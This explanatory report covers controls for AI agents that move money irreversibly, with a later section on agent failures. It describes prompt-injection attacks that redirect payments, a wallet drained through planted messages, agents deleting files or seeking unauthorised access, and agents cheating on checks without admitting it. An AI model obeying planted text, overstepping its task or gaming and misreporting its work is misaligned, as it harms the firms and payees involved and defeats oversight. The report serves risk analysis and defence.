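# Risk controls for AI agents that take irreversible financial actions

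## AI agents that move money, and payments that cannot be taken back

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out by calling other software. While a chatbot asked about a supplier's invoice only produces text, an agent can look up the order, connect to the company's bank and send the money. Developers have connected agents to payment accounts, trading platforms and cryptocurrency wallets, where some of the agents' actions are irreversible. An action is irreversible if the person or firm that took it cannot undo its effect without the consent of whoever gained from it.

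What an agent can do depends on its tools, the functions in other software that its model can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines these tools to study agents' action space, the set of actions they are technically able to take. An agent that can only read bank balances cannot misdirect a payment, however badly its model reasons, but one with a transfer function can. General-purpose tools make the action space harder to see. For example, an agent that controls a web browser and has the right password can pay through the bank's website, even if nobody installed a payment tool.

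Agents also differ in how much people supervise them. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents in commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the agent advises and people act. At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve exceptions. At Level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its activity periodically. At Level 3, people set only the goals and constraints. The survey focuses mainly on Levels 2 and 3, where people don't check each transaction before it goes out.

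### One payment, from goal to settlement

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent pays its suppliers at Level 2. The agent makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day, averaging $5,000 each, through an instant payment system, which delivers money between bank accounts within seconds. All figures for this company, here and later, are invented.

A payment begins when someone in the finance department writes a goal in ordinary language, such as "pay the invoices due today that match a purchase order." The model then plans to list the invoices, find the order behind each one, compare the bank details with the supplier's record, pay, and write the result into the accounts. Nobody programmed that sequence in advance, and the model may change it halfway through, for example if an order is missing.

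To act on the plan, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and gives its inputs, here the payee's account number, the amount, the currency and a reference. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to the agents that connect to it.

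The payment function sends an instruction to the company's bank with the company's credentials attached. The bank checks the credentials and the balance, and screens the payment for sanctions and fraud. It can't see the agent's reasoning, so a payment to the wrong supplier can pass these checks if the credentials are valid and the amount is plausible. Some large banks refuse outside agents altogether. The company can withdraw the instruction until the bank acts on it. That may be most of a day for a transfer scheduled for the next morning, but for an instant payment it is only as long as the bank's checks take.

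Settlement is the movement of money that completes the payment. The company's bank passes the payment to the instant payment system, the supplier's bank accepts it, and the supplier's balance goes up. The agent then receives a message that the payment succeeded, which is accurate even when the money has gone to the wrong account.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It added that an agent's unauthorised actions may be difficult or impossible to remedy.

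An outsider can also cause the error through prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the company's instructions and the contents of an invoice as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which words it should obey. An attacker may be able to redirect a payment just by adding a line to an invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update its records before paying.

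### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality is the point at which a payment or trade becomes legally unconditional and irrevocable. Lawmakers want such a point because recipients often spend the money soon after they get it. A supplier that receives $5,000 in the morning may spend it by noon. If a court could cancel the first payment because the payer's bank failed that evening, every later payment made with that money would also be in doubt. Some countries' insolvency laws once allowed this under a "zero-hour" rule, which voided a bankrupt bank's transactions from the start of the day it went bankrupt. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 shielded payments inside designated systems from such rules. Finality is deliberate and useful, but it also protects dishonest payees and people who were paid by mistake.

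Customers can sometimes recover a payment after the transfer between banks is final. For example, a card payment can be final between the banks while the cardholder can still dispute it for months. If the dispute succeeds, the banks make a new transfer in the opposite direction instead of reversing the original. Payment systems differ in who can force that second transfer and how long they have to do so.

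| System | Who can undo it | For how long | What is left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback that the merchant may contest | Usually about 120 days | A claim against the merchant |
| Ordinary bank transfer (US automated clearing house) | The payer or its bank, for defined errors such as a duplicate, a wrong payee or a wrong amount | Five banking days after settlement | A request to the payee |
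| Instant payment | The payer, only before its bank sends the payment | Usually seconds | A request to the payee |
| Trade in US shares on an exchange | The exchange, if the price was clearly erroneous | A firm must normally ask within 30 minutes | An opposite trade at the current price |
| Blockchain transfer | The sender, only by replacing it before the network records it | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer | A request to the recipient, or for some tokens a freeze by the issuer |

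Card payments are the easiest to reverse because merchants must accept the chargeback rules in order to take cards. Ordinary transfers are easier to stop partly because they are slow. The US automated clearing house processes payments in batches, so a company that spots a mistake early can often stop the payment before its bank releases the file. Instant payment systems deliberately removed that delay because customers want speed. After an instant payment, the payer can only ask for the money back through the banks, although some countries give fraud victims refund and reimbursement rights.

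A share trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches their orders. In the United States, the shares and cash change hands one business day later, but neither side can use that day to withdraw.

A public blockchain has no operator with the power to reverse an entry. Recipients of Bitcoin commonly wait for six blocks of transactions, about an hour, before they treat a payment as settled, because each new block makes the earlier ones harder to displace. A firm that has paid the wrong supplier cannot count on the kind of exception made on the Ethereum network in 2016. After a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, most of those running the network adopted new software that moved the coins to where investors could reclaim them.

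### Legal, technical and practical irreversibility

A payment is legally irreversible when the rules give the payer no right to revoke it, and technically irreversible when the system has no way to force its return. It is practically irreversible when the right and the means both exist but the money has gone or the price has moved.

The three often do not go together. A payer cannot revoke a settled instant payment, yet the payee's bank could return the money in seconds if the payee agreed. In many countries the payer also has a legal claim against someone who received money by mistake, although pursuing it may mean suing a stranger. A court can order a thief to return stolen cryptocurrency, but the order may be impossible to carry out without the thief's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers from a wallet. A company may discover a misdirected ordinary transfer on the second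 day, within the five-day window, but find that the payee has already emptied the account.

Trades can be irreversible in practice even when no one has done anything wrong. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 by mistake, for $500,000. The firm can offset the purchase by selling the same number of shares. If the price has fallen to $49, the sale brings in $490,000, so the firm again holds no shares but has lost $10,000 before fees. A large enough sale will itself push the price down further, increasing the loss.

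A firm has some control over whether a payment is legally and technically reversible, because it can use a different payment system or write a right of return into its supplier contracts. Its main defence against practical irreversibility is to notice the error quickly, before the recipient spends the money or the market moves.

### How far finance uses agents in 2026

Financial firms have taken up agents quickly, though much of that use moves no money. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions and found that 52% had actively adopted agentic AI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) printed that figure in June 2026 beside a Reuters story on the Financial Stability Board's draft. The 52% includes the 29% of firms that were still piloting agents;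 only 23% had moved beyond a pilot to the stages the Centre calls scaling or transforming. Adoption was 57% among the technology firms and 45% among the traditional institutions. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Fintech News, and the share may well have risen since.

The 52% covers agentic AI used for any purpose. One large bank described by the Financial Stability Board runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. A bank like that could fairly call itself an adopter, even though its agent does not make payments.

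The Financial Stability Board wrote in June that there was "little evidence at present" of generative AI being used for fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Interest has grown since then, and the Board gave that growth as one reason for strengthening its recommendations on agents in its final guidance in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

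The supply of payment tools has grown faster than the evidence that anyone uses them. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the servers in the collection. These counts rely on a language model's classifications, which human checkers agreed with 83% of the time.

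These counts could be too high or too low. The study's download figures include every installation, many of them probably by developers trying things out, even if an agent never called the tool. The collection also leaves out tools that banks and companies have built privately, and a count of payment servers misses browser tools that can reach a payment page. Tools that act on the outside world, rather than reading or analysing data, went from 27% to 65% of downloads over the study's 16 months. Stein also found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, where a payer has few ways to get money back.

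Some of these payments need no person at any stage. Under x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an agent requests data from a server and receives the web's standard "Payment Required" code and payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. The sums so far look small. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for transactions made without escrow or verification between agents on one platform, Virtuals.

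### What mistakes cost the example company

The invented company's agent is a much heavier user, making 400 payments a day worth $2 million in total, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong and the company never recovers 95% of misdirected money, the agent makes one wrong payment every five working days on average, and each costs the company 0.95 × $5,000 = $4,750. Over a year of 250 working days, the company loses $237,500 on total payments of $500 million. That is less than a twentieth of one per cent, and many finance directors would accept it as a cost of doing business.

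The average is calculated as if errors arrive one at a time, but a corrupted supplier list or a successful prompt injection could redirect every payment the agent makes. In one hour, the agent would send 50 payments, worth $250,000, to the wrong accounts. The company would lose $237,500 of that, as much as it loses to ordinary errors in a year. Each minute before somebody noticed would cost about $4,000.

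## How agents differ from rule engines, robotic process automation, fraud scoring and algorithmic trading

Firms automated payments and trades for decades before language models existed, and many of the controls they now apply to agents date from that time. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts this history into three generations. Algorithmic finance automated rules, such as how to split a large share order into small ones. Machine-learning finance automated predictions, such as the chance that a borrower will default, but left people to decide how to act on them. Agentic finance automates the whole workflow, from gathering information to acting on it.

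Gong identifies additional risks with each generation. Early trading programs raised concerns about their speed and their effect on prices. Prediction models added overfitting, where a model matches past data closely but fails on new cases. Agents add loss of control and the possibility that many firms' systems will act alike. The generations overlap in practice, so a rule engine, a fraud model and an agent may all handle the same payment.

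Each older kind of system has a control that developed alongside it and relies on some property of that system. For example, testing a rule once is enough because the rule always gives the same answer for the same input. A firm can reuse a control on an agent only if the agent shares the property that the control relies on.

### Rule engines

A rule engine is software that compares each transaction with a list of written conditions and takes the action specified for the conditions the transaction meets. A company's accounts software might approve an invoice if it matches a purchase order, totals less than $10,000 and names a supplier on file. The software can usually only approve a transaction, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the rules and stored data don't change, the same invoice always gets the same answer.

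If an invoice meets none of the conditions, the engine falls back on a default, which a careful designer sets to "refer". Invoices that satisfy the conditions but defeat their purpose are harder to handle. For example, a rule that sends every invoice of $10,000 or more to a manager won't catch two invoices of $9,000 from the same supplier on the same day. Long lists of rules also become hard to maintain, because a new rule may contradict one written ten years earlier.

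Firms control rule engines by testing the rules before using them. Staff write test cases for each condition, including amounts just below and just above each threshold. They also run a proposed rule over past transactions to count how many it would have stopped.

### Robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA) software operates other programs through their screens, imitating a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. Firms use it where old systems cannot exchange data directly. An RPA bot might open an email attachment, copy the invoice number and amount into the accounts program and press "submit". The bot's login often permits much more than this, but the bot cannot choose an action outside its script.

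RPA is brittle. If a software update moves a button or a new warning appears on the screen, the bot usually stops. Sometimes it carries on, types the right value into the wrong field, and repeats the mistake on every invoice until somebody notices.

The usual control in robotic process automation is an exception queue, a list of items the bot could not finish, which staff complete by hand. Because the bot gets stuck on most unusual cases, those cases reach staff without anyone having to define "unusual" in advance.

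### Fraud scoring

A fraud-scoring model estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Developers train it on past payments that investigators have labelled genuine or fraudulent, and it learns which combinations of features tended to accompany fraud, such as a new payee, a large amount and an unfamiliar device. The model produces only a score, and a separate rule engine applies the bank's thresholds to it. For example, a bank might release payments that score below 700 out of 1,000, ask the customer to confirm those between 700 and 900, and hold the rest.

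A fraud-scoring model returns a score for every payment, even one unlike anything in its training data, so a new type of scam can receive a low score. Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the model, which becomes less accurate unless the bank retrains it.

False alarms are common because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine payments. The bank then holds 1,079 payments, of which 999 are genuine.

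Banks control such models through validation, in which staff who did not build the model check whether it works. In 2011 guidance, US bank supervisors asked banks to review a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. Validators also test the model on labelled payments that the developers kept out of the training data.

### Algorithmic trading

A trading algorithm places, changes and cancels orders in a market according to a strategy that its designers fixed in advance. It often does so within thousandths of a second. One common type buys a large block of shares gradually over a day so that the purchase moves the price less. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems, whose strategy is fixed, from trading agents, which would change their strategy as market conditions changed.

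A trading algorithm keeps applying its formula to incoming prices even in conditions that nobody planned for. It can send many bad orders before a person reacts, as happened in 2012 at the US broker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Brokers therefore use pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks on each order just before it reaches the exchange, and the US market access rule requires them. A limit might block any order for more than 20,000 shares or at a price more than 5% from the last trade. The check does not depend on what produced the order, so it works equally well for a good strategy, a bad one or a software fault.

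### What agents do differently

An agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. With 12 tools and five steps, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible sequences, before counting payees and amounts. Most are pointless and the agent will never try them, but nobody can list in advance the ones it will try. An RPA script, by contrast, has one sequence and perhaps a few branches.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes agents as able to act "without predefined rules or logic programming". Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. This description is true of the model but not of the whole system, because the software around the model can still impose fixed rules on every tool call.

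Agents also interpret text. The older systems need an amount in the amount field, whereas an agent can read a letter in which a supplier explains that it has merged with another firm and will send one combined invoice. The same ability allows prompt injection. According to Mao and colleagues, researchers were designing secure payment schemes for software that pays on its own long before language models existed. The new element, in their view, is the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language.

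The same agent can treat the same invoice differently on two occasions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different plan. Firms can remove most of this randomness, but the agent will still respond to small changes in its inputs, such as the order in which a search returns emails.

An agent improvises when it meets a case its designers did not foresee. This is much of the reason for using one, but it also means that an agent can combine several small steps, each of them permitted, into a result nobody would have approved.

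Ruppert lists seven kinds of risk. Several also apply to scoring models, including bias, weak knowledge of the field, mishandled personal data and decisions that are hard to trace. An agent may also exceed the authority its user meant to give it, which is much less of a problem for the older systems because their designers wrote down each action in advance.

| System | Action space | Flexibility | Typical failure | Usual control |
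|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Approve, refuse or refer | None beyond its written conditions | Passes a case that meets the conditions but defeats their purpose | Rule testing |
| Robotic process automation | The steps in its script | Very little; it usually stops when a screen changes | Repeats one mistake on every item | Exception queue |
| Fraud scoring | Produce a score | Scores any payment, however unfamiliar | Misses new scams and flags genuine payments | Model validation |
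| Algorithmic trading | Place, change and cancel orders | Reacts to prices within a fixed strategy | Sends many bad orders very quickly | Pre-trade limits |
| AI agent | Anything its tools and credentials allow, in any order | Interprets new cases and improvises | Combines permitted steps into a harmful result, or obeys planted text | Restricted tools, limits, human approval, logs and an emergency stop |

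Most of the controls in the last row are borrowed. Gong's design for a financial agent, for example, places approval steps, position limits, audit logs, monitoring and an emergency stop, all of which trading firms already use, between the agent's proposals and the market.

### One invoice with new bank details

The invented company receives a $5,000 invoice from a supplier it has paid for years. The purchase order matches, but the invoice has a new account number and a note saying the supplier has changed banks. The note may be true, or it may come from a criminal who has broken into the supplier's email, a common form of payment fraud. The standard defence is to call the supplier on a number the company already had on file.

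A rule engine compares the account number on the invoice with the supplier's record, finds a mismatch and refers the invoice to a person. This is the right result, but only because the record is correct. If a clerk has already updated the record because of an earlier fake letter, the numbers match and the engine approves the payment.

An RPA script that copies the account number from the invoice pays the criminal, while one that takes it from the supplier's record pays the old account. The second method defeats the fraud, but if the supplier really has closed the old account, the payment will probably bounce.

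The bank's fraud model scores the payment without receiving the invoice. The company has never paid this account before, which raises the score. The ordinary amount, usual time of day and valid credentials lower it. If the score is 640, the bank releases the payment.

A trading algorithm does not pay invoices, but it may buy the currency for them. If the supplier bills in euros, the algorithm buys them at a fair price and in a reasonable quantity, and the trade passes every pre-trade limit even though the euros then go to the criminal.

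The agent has to interpret the note. It may do better than any of the other systems, for instance by comparing the message with older ones, noticing that one letter in the sender's address has changed, and holding the invoice. Or it may search the mailbox for confirmation, find a second message from the same criminal, accept it, update the supplier's record and pay.

In that second outcome, the agent never exceeds its permissions. The company gave it access to the mailbox to resolve queries, to supplier records to correct mistakes, and to the payment function to pay invoices. A rule that the account number must match the supplier's record doesn't block the payment, because the agent changed the record a few seconds earlier. Many finance departments have one employee maintain supplier records and another release payments so that nobody can do both, and giving an agent both tools removes that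 separation.

The criminal needed only a false statement in the note, not an instruction to the agent, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would have found nothing suspicious.

### Which older controls still work

Rule testing relies on the system giving the same answer to the same input each time, which agents do not do. In the example company, one payment in 2,000 is wrong. If staff test the agent on 1,000 payments, they have about a 61% chance of seeing no errors, or (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need about 6,000 test payments, equal to 15 working days of the agent's output. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the test payments resemble the real ones. The second assumption fails when a criminal designs an invoice to deceive the agent.

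The company can still use rule testing on a policy check, which is ordinary software that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. A rule that refuses payment to any account the agent has added needs only a few test cases. That rule would have stopped the payment to the criminal, however convincing the emails were.

Exception queues rely on the software stopping when it hits a problem. If the payment function rejects an account number because a digit is missing, an RPA bot puts the invoice in the queue. An agent may instead search the mailbox for another number and try again. People can still handle the unusual cases, but separate software has to pick them out, since the agent may treat a case as solved when a person would not.

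Model validation assumes that a model stays the same between testing and use. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that agents break this assumption because outside suppliers update the underlying models on their own schedule and because tools return different information from day to day. In one of Han's experiments, on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could therefore not reproduce the original refusal.

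A bank that builds its own scoring model can avoid this by keeping the old version. It has less control over a model it rents from a supplier. Han points out that locking the version number does not preserve everything else that affected the decision. Running an open model on the bank's own computers would prevent surprise updates, but the bank would still need to save the emails and web pages the agent read.

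Han calls the arrangement of agents a hidden policy layer, because changing which agent acts first can change the financial result even when the model stays the same. In the invoice case, an agent that checks bank details would catch the mismatch if it ran before the agent that updates supplier records, but would find nothing wrong if it ran afterwards.

Consistent answers do not prove that an agent works. An agent that held every invoice, for example, would be perfectly consistent but useless. In tests on real credit applications, Han found that a system can reproduce its decisions perfectly even when it has lost the ability to tell one case from another.

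Han concludes that a firm should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, its arrangement or the evidence kept about it changes materially. The evidence seems to support this better than it supports abandoning validation. Repeated testing measures how an agent behaves today, but the results go out of date sooner than they would for a scoring model.

Pre-trade limits carry over to agents best because they don't depend on how the system reaches its decision. A cap of $10,000 per payment works the same way whether the request comes from a script, an agent or a thief. Supplier account numbers are harder to check than trade prices. A trading system can compare an order's price with the public market price, but no public source lists the correct account number for each supplier. The company has to check the number against its own supplier records, and that check is worthless if the agent can edit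 them.

Caps on single actions also miss harm that builds up over several actions. If an hour-long attack on the example company made 50 payments of $5,000 each, all of them would pass a $10,000 cap.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Some regulators see no need for a separate legal category for agents. Britain's competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, agree in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that existing law applies to agents and that a firm remains responsible for complying with it. FINRA likewise reminds brokers that its rules, which it intends to be technology neutral, still apply to their use of generative AI.

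There is a good argument for holding agents to the same rules as older automation. A customer who loses $5,000 is equally harmed whether a clerk, a script or an agent caused the loss, and a firm should not be able to escape liability by changing its software. Rules about one technology also go out of date quickly. Speed and opacity are not new either, since trading algorithms already act faster than people can follow and many fraud models are hard to explain.

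Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The DRCF counts any software that takes in data, makes decisions and acts as an agent, whether or not it uses a language model. That would include trading algorithms, which financial regulators have supervised for decades. Mao and colleagues exclude trading programs that follow fixed rules, so by their definition the problem of supervising agents is much newer.

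Existing law settles who is responsible when an agent pays a criminal, but it is much less help to engineers deciding whether the agent is ready to use. The DRCF says that firms should define clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also warns that a group of agents can cause harm even if each one seems harmless by itself, so a firm could test every agent separately and miss the problem.

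The Financial Stability Board also favours technology-neutral supervision, but its June draft described risks that ordinary model validation would struggle to catch. Agents may change their own objectives as they work, and some of their errors may appear only in live use. The Board suggested that firms may sometimes need another AI system to monitor an agent.

Agents also differ from employees, so treating them as staff doesn't solve the problem. The Express Tribune reported that the Board's final guidance in October dropped a recommendation that firms regard AI as "synthetic employees". The new text says agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Ruppert argues that agents lack the tacit knowledge employees have. A clerk who spoke to a supplier last week might know that it had no plans to change banks, even though nobody wrote that down.

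The regulators' position on legal responsibility is therefore well supported. The stronger claim is that firms can control agents with the methods they already use for models and algorithms. This is true of methods that limit what an agent may do, but not of most methods that test how it decides.

### Agents combined with older systems

Many firms will be able to use both agents and the older systems. Ruppert describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. Three of them detect fraud, automate office processes and execute trades, which older software already does. The others hold conversations, write software and watch for market abuse and money laundering.

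The bank in the Financial Stability Board's case study combines an agent with a rule engine. The agent proposes fraud rules for analysts to approve. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from payments and customer activity, and its staff built the agent in three months. According to the Board, the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier. The Board does not separate the agent's contribution from other causes, such as a change in the number of attacks.

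This arrangement restores much of what rule testing needs, because the agent's written rule gives the same answer every time even though the agent's reasoning may vary. Analysts can read the rule, run it over last month's payments and withdraw it if it works badly. They have time to do this because a proposed rule, unlike an instant payment, can wait for an hour.

When an analyst approves a fraud rule proposed by an agent, the approval applies to every payment the rule covers, so one mistake can affect many payments. If a new rule is too broad, the bank holds genuine payments and can release them later, but if the analyst approves replacing a good rule with one that is too narrow, stolen money leaves the bank and may never be recovered. Analysts therefore have reason to examine proposals to loosen or remove rules more closely than proposals to add them.

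A company can also keep its RPA bot for routine invoices and give the exception queue to an agent, since that queue is where staff spend their time. The queue contains invoices with missing purchase orders, odd amounts and new bank details, which used to go to a person because the bot couldn't handle them. An agent that is right on 1,999 of 2,000 ordinary invoices may do much worse on these, and the company won't see this in the agent's average accuracy.

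## How agents have failed in tests and in use

An agent that handles money can make an honest mistake, be deceived by something it reads, go beyond its instructions, or make unfinished work look finished. Firms need different tests for each. Running an agent on ordinary invoices shows how often it makes honest mistakes, but shows little about how it handles invoices that criminals write to deceive it.

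Researchers have run many experiments on manipulation, mostly with simulated money. Few losses have been publicly documented, mostly in cryptocurrency, where anyone can see the transfers. Mao and colleagues describe 12 ways a fault in one part of a payment agent can cause harm in another. They call three of these more speculative because few incidents or experiments demonstrate them directly.

### Honest errors

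In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X its entire holding of one token. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that this was 1,000 times the intended amount and worth roughly $250,000, which would make the intended gift about $250. Two accounts differ on the cause, though neither describes an attack. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the agent misread a plea for a small donation, while Sikder blames a software bug.

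A more controlled test had a better result. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested ChatGPT's reasoning model as a bank's cash manager. A cash manager decides which payments to send now and which to hold, so that the bank doesn't run short before other banks pay it. In simulated scenarios with sudden cash shortages and competing payments, the model kept a reserve, put urgent payments first and balanced speed against the use of cash, much as a prudent human manager would. It did this without special training.

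But the model only made recommendations, and the scenarios described each problem clearly. In the journal version, Aldasoro and Desai call the scenarios "stylized" and ask whether such models can help with the job. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reason about a cash problem, but it doesn't show how often an agent would make mistakes when sending thousands of payments through real software.

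Agents do worse when they have to search and compare. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The market had two versions, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were invented restaurants and building contractors. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and ran each experiment five times.

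Each purchase's score was its value to the customer minus the price paid. The value was twice the average price, or zero if the order was missing any required item or feature. If a meal costs $10 on average, the customer therefore gains $10 from a correct order at that price and loses $10 on a wrong one.

When a search returned the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible score. The agents did worse with longer lists of ordinary search results. Going from three results to 100 in the larger restaurant market cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

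Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only about 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the mildest case. A company whose purchasing agent behaved like this would overpay, even though no single payment would look wrong.

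The weakest model, Qwen3-14b, had more basic problems. In seven runs that researchers reviewed by hand, it stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, and bought far too much. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Manipulation through content

Much of the research on prompt injection uses AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that includes a simulated bank account. Researchers give the agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read during the task. One of the benchmark's original attacks addresses the model by name and is worded as if the user had written it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used this attack again on a banking agent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

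The attacks in the original benchmark are fixed, so a defence can do well by recognising their wording. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a user asks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to pay a bill containing hidden text that is meant to redirect the money. A filter that scores each sentence and removes suspicious ones stopped every fixed attack on the banking tasks. AutoDojo also generates adaptive attacks, which have the same goal but use different words.

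Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences on AgentDojo. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the researchers searched for wording that worked against each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

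In Microsoft's market, some businesses put false claims or planted instructions (prompt injection) in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also made extra payments to businesses that used fake credentials or invented reviews.

Some payment protocols, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol, require a digitally signed mandate that records what a customer has authorised an agent to do. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack on Google's protocol in which text in a product description changed how the agent ranked products before anyone signed the mandate. The resulting mandate had a valid signature but did not match what the customer wanted. A signature shows that nobody altered the mandate after signing, but it does not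 protect against a wrong choice made earlier.

Attackers have also stolen real money. In May 2026, the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* recorded a theft of tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker sent a coded message on X that led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer the tokens. According to Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*, the same method had worked on the same wallet 14 months earlier. The developers had added a safeguard, but it was lost when an engineer rewrote the system, because nobody had recorded it as a permanent requirement.

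A large life insurer found a similar weakness during testing, before it caused any loss. The Financial Stability Board included the case in its final report of October 2026, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarised. People manipulated the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The agents did not try to make payments, but an agent with access to both files and a bank account could delete data or misdirect money.

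### Exceeding instructions

An agent can exceed its instructions even when no one is attacking it. For example, an agent told to pay the invoices due today might also pay next week's to clear the list. Every payee and amount would be correct, but the company would lose the use of that money until the invoices were due, and the chance to dispute them before paying.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints about agents from public websites. Of its 3,607 reports, 43.4% involve overeagerness (the agent did more than the user asked) and 17.2% involve destructive actions. A report can fall into both groups. The project rated 121 reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

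These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and people rarely post about uneventful ones. A language model sorted the reports, nobody has verified them, and few are likely to concern payments. The collection is more useful as a list of behaviour to test for.

Agents also overstep in controlled tests. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

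### Gaming the task

An agent can satisfy the check on a task without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. An accounts agent told to empty the exception queue could mark difficult invoices as resolved without resolving them. It could also split a large invoice to stay below an approval threshold.

In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

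| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test is too small to separate models with similar scores. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

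Even 0.8% is 16 times the example company's rate of one wrong payment in 2,000. The two figures measure different things, though, because paying a routine invoice may offer no shortcut. The ranking also differs for other risks. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection.

The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

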